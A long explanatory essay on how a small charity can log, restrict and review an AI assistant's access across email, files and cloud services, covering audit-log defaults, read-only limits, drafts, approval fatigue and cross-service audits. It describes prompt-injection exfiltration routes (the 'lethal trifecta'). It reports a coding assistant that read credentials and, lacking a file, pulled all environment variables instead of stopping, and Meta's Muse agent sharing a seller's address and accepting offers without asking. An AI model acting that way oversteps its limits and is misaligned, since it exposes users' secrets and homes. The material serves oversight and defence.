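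Customers can also create gaps themselves. New activity takes a few minutes to appear in the API, so a script that asks only for sessions updated since its last run can permanently miss one that Anthropic's system was still processing. Anthropic advises starting each search a few minutes earlier and removing duplicates.

These fuller transcripts, added since July, require an Enterprise plan, so the charity might not have them. The event stream is also available on the cheaper Team plan, but it now holds less by default. In July, Clinton wrote that it included prompt text unless an administrator objected. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the organisation turns them on through a setting on each computer.

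With the default settings, the office manager's stream would show that she had submitted a prompt, that a tool had run successfully and what the permission decision was. Anthropic attaches the same identifier to every event that one prompt triggers, so she could group the three calls. But the stream would omit "15:00 UTC", the detail that explains the mistake. Turning on tool details would add it if she had started the session in the desktop app, but not if she had made the request from her phone, because those sessions send only basic information whatever the setting.

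### Sensitive data and watching staff

The thinner default has an advantage because complete logs can harm the people recorded in them. Anthropic warns that passwords and personal data are not masked in its local session transcripts, which it keeps for six years by default. If the office manager asked the assistant to help word a complaint about her director, a reviewer could also find the request in the transcripts later and trace it to her.

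A log that leaves out content can still hold personal information. Cowork's event stream always includes the user's email address and the paths of any folders she connects, and a folder name might contain a family's surname.

Bindschaedler and colleagues try to limit who can read the details of each event. Their recorder encrypts those details with a different key for every event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and learn nothing about the contents of the rest. An auditor who obtained the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, could read everything in it. Basic facts, such as the time and the name of the tool, remain unencrypted.

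This protects staff from the auditor but not from whoever holds the master key, normally their employer. The charity could give that key to a trustee who doesn't manage anyone and require a written reason for each request.

The charity could also log only the fields needed to check its own rules. Suppose one rule is that the assistant may open a family's notes only when someone has asked about that family. To check this, the treasurer needs the instruction, the file's identifier and the time, but not the notes. For calendar changes she needs the full parameters, which are usually harmless. Deciding what to log for each tool takes more work than choosing one setting for everything, but it answers much of the privacy objection and still allows an audit.

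Deleting records sooner would also help, provided they last until somebody has checked them. A treasurer who checks them once a month could find that a 30-day limit had already removed the first few days. In Cowork's local sessions, Anthropic applies the time limit to each exchange with the model separately, so a long session first loses its beginning, where the user usually explained what she wanted.

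## Is read-only access safe to grant?

An organisation that doesn't want to search logs for damage can give an agent read-only access, which lets the agent view data but not change it or send anything. If the charity's assistant had only been able to read the calendar, Thursday's meeting would have stayed at 2 p.m. until the office manager moved it.

An assistant with read-only access can't delete the volunteer rota, overwrite the donor list or pay the wrong invoice, so nobody has to find and reverse such mistakes. Read-only access meets Povey's requirement that every permitted operation have a matching one that restores the data, because reading leaves nothing to restore. The assistant can still misread a file and give a wrong answer, but the office manager has a chance to catch the error before she acts on it. Much of what she wants, such as finding an old email or summarising a long report,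 requires only reading.

Software designers also tend to treat reading as safe. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that an application might run a tool without asking the user if a trusted server labels it read-only. Agents therefore often read data without approval, which makes a record of what they read more important, but often no such record exists.

### Many services don't record reads by default

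A file looks the same after the assistant has read it, so the only evidence of the read is whatever a service or application recorded at the time. Two of the largest cloud platforms, where organisations keep databases and backups, usually don't record reads by default.

According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the platform always logs changes to a service's settings, and customers can't turn this off. By default, it doesn't log who read or wrote the data itself, except in some services in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis product. These defaults apply to Google Cloud, which is separate from the Google Drive service that holds ordinary office files.

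Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar default. Its logging service, CloudTrail, records the creation, modification and deletion of resources such as storage areas. But it doesn't record operations on individual files unless the customer turns this on and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

These defaults leave out changes to files as well as reads. Someone may still notice that a file has changed or disappeared, but a read leaves the file as it was. If the charity kept a backup of its case notes on AWS with the default settings, an agent could open every file without leaving an entry in CloudTrail's event history. Turning on the logs a week later wouldn't recover the missing entries.

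Cost is probably one reason for the defaults, since AWS notes that these events are often high-volume. But customers can limit the logging to one storage area or one type of operation. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a page of security guidance, advises logging these events wherever sensitive data is stored. The charity could log every read of the case notes and leave other reads unlogged.

On Google Cloud, turning on the logs may still leave gaps. Administrators can exempt accounts from logging, so someone should check that the agent's account isn't exempt. Google's Model Context Protocol servers write separate logs under a different service name. Even a person with the Editor role, which allows broad changes to a project, needs another permission to view the logs of reads.

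Google Cloud advertises that all its services accept connections from agents by default, and that customers can use its logs to "perform forensic audits of agentic actions". But a customer who kept the default settings would, in most cases, have no log of what agents read.

The application that runs the agent can fill part of this gap by keeping its own record of each file the agent requests. The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications log tool use for audits but doesn't require it.

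### Data can leave without a "send" button

Read-only access is supposed to prevent an agent from sending data, but the agent can still disclose data in its answers. Suppose an office manager asks for a summary of the month's work for the donor newsletter, and the agent includes a detail that identifies one family. She may paste the summary into the newsletter without noticing the detail.

LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a study of 125 simulated workplace tasks, in which agents built on leading models disclosed inappropriate information in 16% to 51% of cases. LeadDev reports that more capable models did worse, as did agents instructed to search more thoroughly. Rates in real offices could be different, but the study is a reason not to assume that a better model will disclose less. Disclosure in an answer is the easiest kind to notice, because a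 person normally sees the answer.

Unless the model runs on the organisation's own computers, the agent also has to send the contents of any file it uses to the company that provides the model. This is normal, and the provider's contract may protect the data well, but the organisation should decide beforehand which files it is willing to send.

In November 2026 NordLayer, a company that sells security software, published a case in which nobody seems to have decided to give an AI assistant the read access it had. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* recounts that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token it needed. The same file held production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.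 The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service.

The agent then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. Instead of stopping, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share, exposing more passwords. It admitted the mistake and advised replacing the credentials.

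NordLayer has an interest in publicising such cases, because its own monitoring product found this one. TechRadar doesn't name the company involved or mention any misuse of the passwords, so the only harm may have been the need to replace them. But there was no attacker, and the instructions had sent the assistant to that file. The problem was visible in the session records, but apparently nobody noticed it for three weeks. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next, so correcting the assistant once might not have prevented another disclosure.

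### The lethal trifecta

Data can also leave through a web request, and an outsider can cause this kind of leak. A web address can contain text, so an agent that requests a page can send private information to whoever runs the site. Loading an image can leak data the same way, as can a link in the agent's answer if the user clicks it.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described three capabilities that together make read-only access dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A language model receives the user's request and the content it reads as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably separate the user's instructions from anyone else's. If an agent has all three capabilities, a stranger's email could cause it to find private data and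 send that data out. If it lacks any one of them, this kind of theft fails, because the agent has nothing to steal, no instruction from the thief, or no way to deliver the data.

Suppose the charity gives its assistant read-only access to email, calendars, files, chat and accounts, and later adds a tool for opening web pages.

| Capability | Before web access | After web access |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Yes; case notes, donor records and staff email | Yes; the same data |
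| Untrusted content | Yes; anyone can email the charity | Yes; email and any web page the assistant opens |
| A way to send data out | Only if the application loads images or shows links from the assistant's answers | Yes; any request to an outside site |

The new tool supplies the capability that was mostly missing. It probably seems harmless, since the office manager may want it only to look up a supplier's opening hours and it can't alter any of the charity's files. An assistant that can send email already has all three capabilities without the web, which is one argument for limiting it to drafts.

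Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found attacks of this kind since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Most of the vendors promptly fixed the flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He warned that vendors can't do this for users who themselves combine tools from different sources.

Models have become better at resisting such instructions since his post in June 2025, so his claim that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent is now too strong for the best models. But as the benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.7 showed, a persistent attacker has a much better chance than one who tries once, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. Willison considers a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, and he seems right about case notes that the charity can't replace.

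The simplest remedy is not to give web access to the assistant that reads private files. The office manager could look up opening hours with a second assistant that has no access to the charity's data. Copying the answer across herself would be slightly less convenient, but she would see everything that passed between the two.

### What makes access read-only?

The credential sets the strongest limit. If its scope covers only viewing, the outside service will refuse any request to change something, whichever tools the connector offers. The Model Context Protocol specification also allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so a model with a viewing credential might never see a tool for sending email.

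An organisation can also set the limit in the connector, by leaving out the tools that make changes. GitHub, a code-hosting service, offers a read-only mode that does this, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. This limit is weaker if the underlying credential still permits changes, because the vendor might later add a sending tool, as happened with Claude's Gmail connector, or someone might find a way around the connector.

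A second NordLayer case shows how easily someone can get around such a restriction. A company's connection appeared to stop an AI assistant from reading internal pages in Confluence, a documentation service. An employee asked whether an API token, a separate credential, would provide another way in, and it did. TechRadar suggests the employee may only have wanted convenience. The restriction applied only to that connection, so the employee's own account could still create a token that opened the pages.

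The weakest limit is a label, because it doesn't prevent a tool from making changes. In the Model Context Protocol, a server can set "readOnlyHint" to true to indicate that a tool doesn't modify its environment. If the label is missing, the application is supposed to assume that the tool can make changes, possibly destructive ones. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that a server could label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files.

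That is why the current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, lets applications rely on these labels only when they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use an application could make of a label it couldn't trust. An organisation can probably rely on labels from servers it runs itself and use the others only as descriptions.

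Even an accurate read-only label can mislead. A tool that opens web pages modifies nothing, so "readOnlyHint: true" would be correct, but the assistant could use the tool to send data out. The label would also be correct for a tool that returned every password on a computer. The Model Context Protocol has a separate label, "openWorldHint", for tools that interact with the outside world, so an administrator who approved everything marked read-only without checking this label could approve the web tool by accident. Further labels for trust and sensitive data were still drafts when the protocol's maintainers wrote in March 2026. The project plans its next specification for 30 March 2027.

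An administrator can test the read-only limit by asking the assistant to rename a dummy file. The test passes only if the assistant tries and the outside service rejects the change. If the assistant declines to try, the limit hasn't been tested, and the assistant might try next time.

### When reading passes the three tests

Not every file needs the same precautions. If the assistant opens the volunteer rota for no good reason and nobody finds out, it has failed the test of noticing, but the harm is close to zero. That failure is not a good reason to refuse access. The tests matter for files whose disclosure would hurt someone. At the charity, these are mainly the case notes, the donor records and some staff email.

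Reading those files leaves a usable record only if someone turns on logging before granting access. The assistant should also have its own account where the service allows it, so that its reads don't appear under the office manager's name. If it has to use her account, the application's trace needs to list each file the assistant opened.

Someone must then have a reason to look at the record. Suppose the assistant opens 150 files a day, of which three are case notes. Nobody will check 150 entries a day, but a trustee could check the three for case notes in a couple of minutes if they arrived in a daily email. An automatic alert could flag rarer events, such as the assistant opening more than ten families' notes in an hour. A trustee who waited for the treasurer's monthly visit would have about 90 entries to check and would rely on people's memories of why the assistant needed each file.

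The trustee also needs to see the instruction that led to each entry in order to judge it. Narrower access makes this easier because fewer reads need an explanation. Passwords should not be in any folder the assistant can open. It rarely needs to read one for office work, and it may read a whole file to get one line, as in the NordLayer case.

Even then, a check made after the data has left can't bring it back. For the case notes, the charity should also require that the assistant have no web access and that the application not load outside images from its answers. It should read the model provider's terms on storing and using data before it connects the folder. If data still gets out, the charity can use the log to work out which families to warn, whereas without a log it would have to warn all of them or none.

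## Do drafts and approvals give a person real control?

An assistant with read-only access can find an email that needs a reply, but the office manager still has to write the reply. The charity could save her that work without letting the assistant send anything if it limited the assistant to reviewable changes. A reviewable change is one that an agent prepares but that takes effect only when a person accepts it.

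A person usually has more control when an agent gives her changes to review than when it asks her to approve a command, because she can read the finished work when she has time and correct it. But she sees only what the agent produced, not what it read or left out. She loses much of that control if she has too much to review.

### What the reviewer sees

An office manager reviewing an email draft sees the address, the text and any attachments, and the email doesn't go out until she presses send. Suppose a mother writes that she can't collect her food parcel on Tuesday and that her son has developed a nut allergy. The assistant drafts a friendly reply that offers Thursday instead but doesn't mention the allergy. Every sentence in the draft is correct, so the office manager sends it, and the parcel the family collects on Thursday contains peanut butter. She would have caught the omission only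 by reading the mother's email too, which is part of the work she hoped to avoid.

Suggested edits work similarly inside a document. The word processor marks the assistant's proposed insertions and deletions, and the author accepts or rejects each one. If the assistant changes the number of families in a grant report from 412 to 421, the director can see both figures, but not which spreadsheet the new one came from or whether the assistant checked the other figures in the report.

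Programmers use pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that stay separate until someone merges them. The reviewer sees a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions, often with the results of automated tests. The comparison leaves out any file that the agent should have changed but didn't, and it may not make clear what the new code will do when it runs. If the agent has permission to merge its own pull requests, it can do so without anyone reading them.

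A fourth form is a plan that the user previews and applies later. Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud services, first lists what it would create, change or destroy. The user can save this plan, and Terraform will not apply it if its record of those services has changed since. The plan still lacks some details, because the cloud provider supplies them only once the service exists.

That refusal protects against a difference between what a person approves and what happens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the action that a user approves differs from the one that runs. If the charity's assistant proposes moving 40 old files to an archive and a volunteer starts using one of them before the director approves, the assistant should make a new list. Email drafts mostly avoid the problem because the office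 manager sends the text she has just read.

### Gmail has no draft-only scope

Google's list of Gmail scopes shows what each credential would let the assistant do.

| Gmail scope | Can its holder create drafts? | Can its holder send email? |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes |
| Full mailbox access | Yes | Yes |
| Compose scope for add-ons | Yes, while the user interacts with the add-on | Yes, under the same condition |
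| gmail.send | No | Yes |
| gmail.insert | No; it adds messages to the mailbox | No |

Every Google scope that covers drafts also covers sending, so only the connector enforces a draft-only limit. Someone who stole the credential could send email with it. An administrator who relies on this limit should check the connector's list of tools after every update.

In *Agentic Email* (2026), Martin Fowler, a software developer who writes about software design, describes an arrangement that closes this gap. Someone he spoke to has an agent with read-only access to email and no connection to the internet. The agent writes its proposed replies in a text file for the person to review. The file is plain text because HTML, the format behind most styled email, can hide instructions from the reader. If the charity gave its agent only Gmail's read-only scope, Google would reject any attempt to send.

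The arrangement removes the ability to send data out, one of Willison's three dangerous capabilities. It also reduces a risk Fowler raises about password resets, which many services handle by email. An agent that could read and send mail might forward a reset link to a stranger, who could then take over another account. Under this arrangement, the person reading the file would have a chance to stop the link before it was sent.

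Fowler acknowledges that the agent is far less capable than one with full access and that some risk remains. The office manager would have to copy each reply into Gmail herself. If a stranger's email tricked the agent into including a family's address in a reply, she might copy that too.

### Why people approve almost everything

When an agent uses a permission prompt, it waits while a person decides on one action. The office manager can ignore a draft without anything being sent, and the assistant can start on the next email, but ignoring a prompt may stop the work, so she has a reason to click "yes" before reading it.

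*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that previews of file changes and plans give the reviewer the most information. Most approval prompts in real products instead show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

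The same paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. People choose what to report, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail, but they do suggest that long runs of unhelpful prompts lead people to turn the prompts off.

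Anthropic's figures for Claude Code support the same conclusion. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%, so the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Claude may be proposing better actions, or people may be reading the prompts less carefully. Users' settings suggest that many would rather not be asked at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

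Testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in an experiment where Anthropic replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. They worked in a test environment, so they had no code of their own to lose and perhaps less reason to be careful than in ordinary work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing a replacement for these prompts. Even so, people could do several times better on their own projects and still miss many dangerous commands.

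Users reject 39% of plans, which is more encouraging, but that rate probably overstates how many problems they catch. Someone may reject a plan only because she prefers another approach.

In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. These habits are self-reported, but they fit the settings data.

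*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that when people click "yes" out of tiredness, their clicks are a poor guide to what they want. This is a particular problem for permission systems that learn from past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share, and built a model that predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy, or about 15 errors in every 100 predictions. But the participants were considering invented scenarios, and a system that learned from the clicks of a tired office manager might mainly learn to approve requests.

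Even careful reading may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* identifies this as a new problem that agents add to the older ones with permission screens. Suppose the office manager lets the assistant share the "Volunteers" folder through a public link. A week later, she lets it copy the delivery rota into that folder. Both requests look sensible, but together they publish the families' addresses. For her to catch the mistake, the second prompt would need to show that the folder was public.

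Watching an agent work can still give people some protection. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants complete eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on pages designed to manipulate users. In the overseen tasks, they watched a playback of the agent's actions and skipped ahead to signal disagreement. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. The same summary cites research showing that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them, so watching seems to work better against a misleading web page than against a misleading agent.

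### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Blockchain News reports that new Claude Code users approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), and experienced users in about 9%.

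This does not prove that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's post, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may simply reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences. Users may also interrupt Claude without having caught an error, for example to add a detail they forgot.

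A person also has to be present to interrupt an agent. jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI research, gives the median turn as 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch, but by January 2026 the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. An office manager who asks the assistant to sort her inbox and then goes into a meeting gives up the chance to interrupt it.

When she steps in, she needs a way to say what she objects to. If she refuses to let the assistant email the donor list to a printing company, it might share a link to the list instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends giving users one way to deny a single action and another to rule out a whole approach.

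### What "always" allowed

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was trying out Muse, an AI agent from Meta. He asked it to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and chose to always allow it to send replies there. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Robb expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address, but it did both without asking while he wasn't watching.

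The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m., according to screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Robb didn't come down, but at 9:27 p.m. his account automatically sent the buyer the message "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left 11 minutes later and gave Robb a negative rating. Robb learned about the arrangement only when Muse told him it had gone wrong.

Mint reported that Muse accepted an offer of $600, but that figure is probably wrong, because the screenshots show a keyboard listed at CA$15 and Robb complained of a "lowball" offer. Muse made a clearer mistake with another of Robb's items when it suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error.

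Robb's permission covered a reply template containing his address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robb's complaint, because the prompt was about a tool for sending replies and he was thinking about outcomes, such as a stranger coming to his home. Muse has separate checks for some steps, including purchases, but an ordinary chat message can also commit someone to a deal. Robb says Meta plans to make the prompt clearer.

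The messages left a record, and Robb could tell at a glance that they were wrong, but he didn't see them until the buyer had left, and he couldn't take his address back. A draft would have shown him the address before the buyer received it. But reviewing every message is a lot of trouble for a CA$15 keyboard, and people presumably want such an agent to avoid that trouble.

A narrower "Always Allow" might have helped. *Options, Not Clicks* compared ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, with a version that gave unrestricted use of the tool. Of the 16 participants, 15 preferred ConLeash, although its own developers ran the study. For Robb, a useful boundary would have let the agent answer questions about the keyboard but required it to ask before giving out the address. That would be harder to enforce than a limit on which folder an agent can use,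 because software would have to judge what each message meant.

### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

Meta's response illustrates a problem that critics of human oversight described before agents existed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame human operators for the failures of automated systems they could barely control. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which many accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave less attention to the automation's role.

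In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose or built the algorithms to the staff who use them.

This could easily happen at the charity. Suppose the assistant prepares 60 drafts a day and the director gives the office manager an hour to review them, or one minute each. She sends one without noticing that it gives a family's appointment details to another family. The trustees would see that she pressed send, but they might not ask who decided that one minute was enough to check each draft.

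One reply is that someone has to be responsible and that removing the reviewer would leave the families less protected. That is a good reason to keep the review, but it doesn't justify blaming her for errors that few people would catch at that speed.

Drafts can give a reviewer more control than many government algorithms do. A caseworker who receives a risk score may have no independent way to check it, while the office manager can compare a draft with the original email, rewrite it or throw it away. She could do this properly with ten drafts a day, but the criticism that review gives little real control applies much more strongly at 60. The director sets that number and should be responsible for it.

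Green argues that institutions should produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. The charity could do this with a simple test. Over a month, the director could mix ten faulty drafts in with the real ones and count how many the office manager caught. The faulty drafts would be addressed to a test account so they could do no harm. If the manager caught only two, the charity shouldn't treat her approval as a safeguard. Catching nine would be encouraging, though ten drafts are too few to be sure.

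The charity could also ask the office manager about messages that have already gone out. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) collected 121 complete submissions, each covering 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. At the end, participants saw only the actions that had run and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". If the office manager marked a dozen sent messages this way every Friday, she might find she had approved things she didn't want.

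### Undo, and actions that have none

Reviewing an action afterwards can also give a person control. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed "post-facto validation", in which the agent acts, shows the person the result, and lets her keep it or reverse it. People often find it easier to judge a result than the command that will produce it. The office manager would struggle to check a command that reorganises 200 files, but she could open the folder afterwards and see whether it made sense.

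The idea is close to Povey's optimistic security, with a language model in place of the employee. GoEX adds a way to undo actions, and it limits the damage from actions that nobody can undo.

An undo needs an inverse operation and usually some saved data. The system can undo a new calendar entry just by deleting it, but it needs the old time to move a meeting back and a copy to restore an overwritten file. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits to files inside a project skip the automated check because programmers can review them through version control, which stores earlier versions of files. Version control can restore only what someone has saved to it, so before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic gives the check information about what the command would affect.

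Undoing the assistant's changes can also cause new damage if other people have made changes since. Suppose the assistant scrambles the volunteer rota at 9 a.m. and a volunteer adds her name at 10 a.m. If the office manager restores the 8 a.m. version at 11 a.m., the volunteer's name disappears. To keep it, the manager would have to reverse only the assistant's changes, which requires a record of each one. The longer the manager waits, the more changes by other people she has to work around.

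Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Gmail's "Undo Send" button only cancels a message during the delay of up to 30 seconds before Gmail sends it. The charity could hold the assistant's outgoing mail for longer, perhaps an hour, to give the office manager a real chance to stop a bad message. But if she was busy, a held message would go out anyway, whereas a draft would stay unsent. A hold may be good enough for confirming a delivery time, but the charity should use drafts for anything drawn from the case notes.

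If the charity doesn't want to review every action, it can limit the damage the assistant can do. If the assistant buys supplies with a prepaid card holding $200, its mistakes can cost at most $200 until someone adds more money. For email, a rule that the assistant may send only to staff addresses would protect families better than a limit on the number of messages, because one message is enough to reveal a family's history.

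In the formula for expected loss, *I* was the harm that nobody can undo, *h* the further harm per day and *d* the detection delay. A complete undo reduces *I* to zero and a spending limit caps it, but neither shortens *d*. The office manager can move Thursday's meeting back to the afternoon in the calendar, but that won't help much if she finds out about the change when the first volunteer arrives at 10 a.m.

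## What changes when one agent works across many connected tools?

The wrong meeting time was a single entry that anyone who opened the calendar could see. An assistant that works across several services can also cause harm through steps that each look correct in the service where they happened, so the charity could have a good log for every tool and still be unable to audit the whole task.

### One delivery list, three services

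Suppose the charity lets its assistant email volunteers, and the office manager asks it to send Tuesday's delivery list to Sam, a volunteer driver. The assistant opens the list in the shared drive and checks the team chat for late changes. A caseworker has written that the parcel for flat 4 should go to the neighbour, and that the case notes explain why. The assistant opens the notes, then emails Sam the list, adding that the mother in flat 4 is in hospital for kidney treatment. Sam didn't need to know about the treatment to deliver the parcel.

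The assistant broke no rule, because it may read the drive, read the chat and email volunteers. A trustee who looked into it later would find roughly this:

| Service | What its log would show | What the log would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | An app opened the delivery list and one family's case notes through the office manager's account | Why it opened them and where the contents went |
| Chat | Nothing, on the charity's plan | The message that led the assistant to the case notes |
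| Email | A message from the office manager to Sam, with the subject "Tuesday deliveries" | Where the sentence about the hospital came from |

None of the three logs would include the office manager's instruction, or anything to show that these calls belonged to one task.

The drive entries are also easy to miss. When an app opens a file through Google's programming interface, Google records it as "Item content accessed", not as a view or a download, so a trustee who searched for views and downloads would find neither file. Only that label and the app's name suggest that the office manager didn't open the files herself.

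According to Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*, only customers on the Enterprise plan can use its audit log, and they can't use it to monitor message content. According to Google's *Gmail log events*, the email log includes the sender, recipient, subject and attachment names, and some administrators can also open the message. Google has added fields for agents, but so far they cover only automations built in its Workspace Studio and don't appear in entries for message delivery.

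The assistant's own trace covers all these calls, so it is the best single record of the task if somebody keeps it in enough detail. It is not enough when a second application does part of the work. It also comes from the vendor whose agent the trustee is checking, so the services' logs are her only independent evidence.

### From 40 paths to 54

Suppose the charity connects more services over the following year, until the assistant can read from eight sources: email, calendar, drive, chat, accounts, a donor database, the volunteer sign-up form and a route planner. It can send information out through five channels: email, calendar invitations, shared drive links, chat channels with outside guests, and invoices. Information from any source could leave through any channel, which makes 8 × 5 = 40 paths.

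The office manager now asks for a text-messaging connector that can both read and send, and the director approves it. There are now nine sources and six channels, which make 54 paths. This one approval added 14 of them: eight from the old sources to text messages, five from incoming texts to the old channels, and one from incoming texts to outgoing texts. If there are already *s* sources and *c* channels, a connector that both reads and sends adds *s* + *c* + 1 paths, so each such approval adds more than the one before.

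This count is crude because it treats putting the volunteer rota in a calendar invitation the same as putting a family's history in an invoice. It also leaves out indirect paths, such as when the assistant copies a case note into chat on Monday and emails it to someone from there on Friday. If only the drive and the donor database hold sensitive records, just ten of the original 40 paths need careful thought. Adding text messaging raises that to 12, or to 18 if families start texting private details to the charity. The count is still useful for deciding what to remove, since dropping one outward channel would eliminate eight of the original 40 paths, while dropping one source would eliminate only five.

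Organisations rarely reassess an agent's combined access across its connected tools. The Indian Express quotes Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, on agents whose access expands without anyone asking whether it still suits the original task. "Nothing dramatic happens in any single moment," he says. Vendors can also add actions to a connected app, as happened with Claude's Gmail connector. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) advises administrators to decide whether to enable such actions automatically or review them first.

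Security vendors have published figures that fit Arora's description, though each sells a remedy. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while only 33% granted least-privilege access. The rest used broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Granting broad permissions and reviewing them regularly isn't neglect, so the gap between confidence and practice is probably smaller than the difference between those two figures.

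Agents can also keep their access after they stop being used. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes Arrakis Security's analysis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. A quarterly schedule could explain some of these, but not the 44% that hadn't run for 180 days.

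Gradual growth is easy to remedy. When the text-messaging request arrives, the director should review the whole list of connectors and ask what could now end up in a text message. At the same time, she can remove any connector nobody has used since the last request.

### Joining the records

To audit the email to Sam, a trustee has to combine entries from different logs into one sequence. This would be easy if every service recorded the same task identifier in its log, as Cowork's event stream does for all the calls from one prompt. She could then search for "task 118" and get the file reads, the chat search and the email in order.

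Some of the tools for this exist. The release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) describe fixed names for the fields that carry such an identifier, so a trace can start in the application and follow a tool call through the connector's server to whatever that server calls next. Several developers were already doing this in their own way. But no one has to store the identifier just because its field has a fixed name, and neither Google's published lists of Drive and Gmail log fields nor Slack's sample entries include one.

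Without a shared identifier, the trustee has to match entries by time. The services' clocks must agree, or the email might appear to come before the file that the assistant used to write it. She also has to use the time each event happened, because entries can arrive late. OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in its compliance logs within 30 minutes, and Google warns that some printing entries can take 12 hours or more. Even with perfect clocks, she can't use times to separate two tasks that run at once. If the assistant was also writing a grant report from the same case notes at 10:02, the file read at that time could belong to either task.

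The records must also show who was acting for whom. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a design for this to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The user's application, the agent and the outside service would each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier, so that no single observer has to be trusted with everything. In sample records from the first version of the draft, an agent with permission to write to a user's calendar adds an event, then allows a second agent to send email until 10:30. Each record points to the previous logged event, and a separate type of record tracks changes in permission, so an auditor could work out what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

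Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude. It is also far from being a standard. In July 2026 the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on the subject. A working group has adopted a separate draft on how agents should prove their identity, so a standard for that may arrive sooner.

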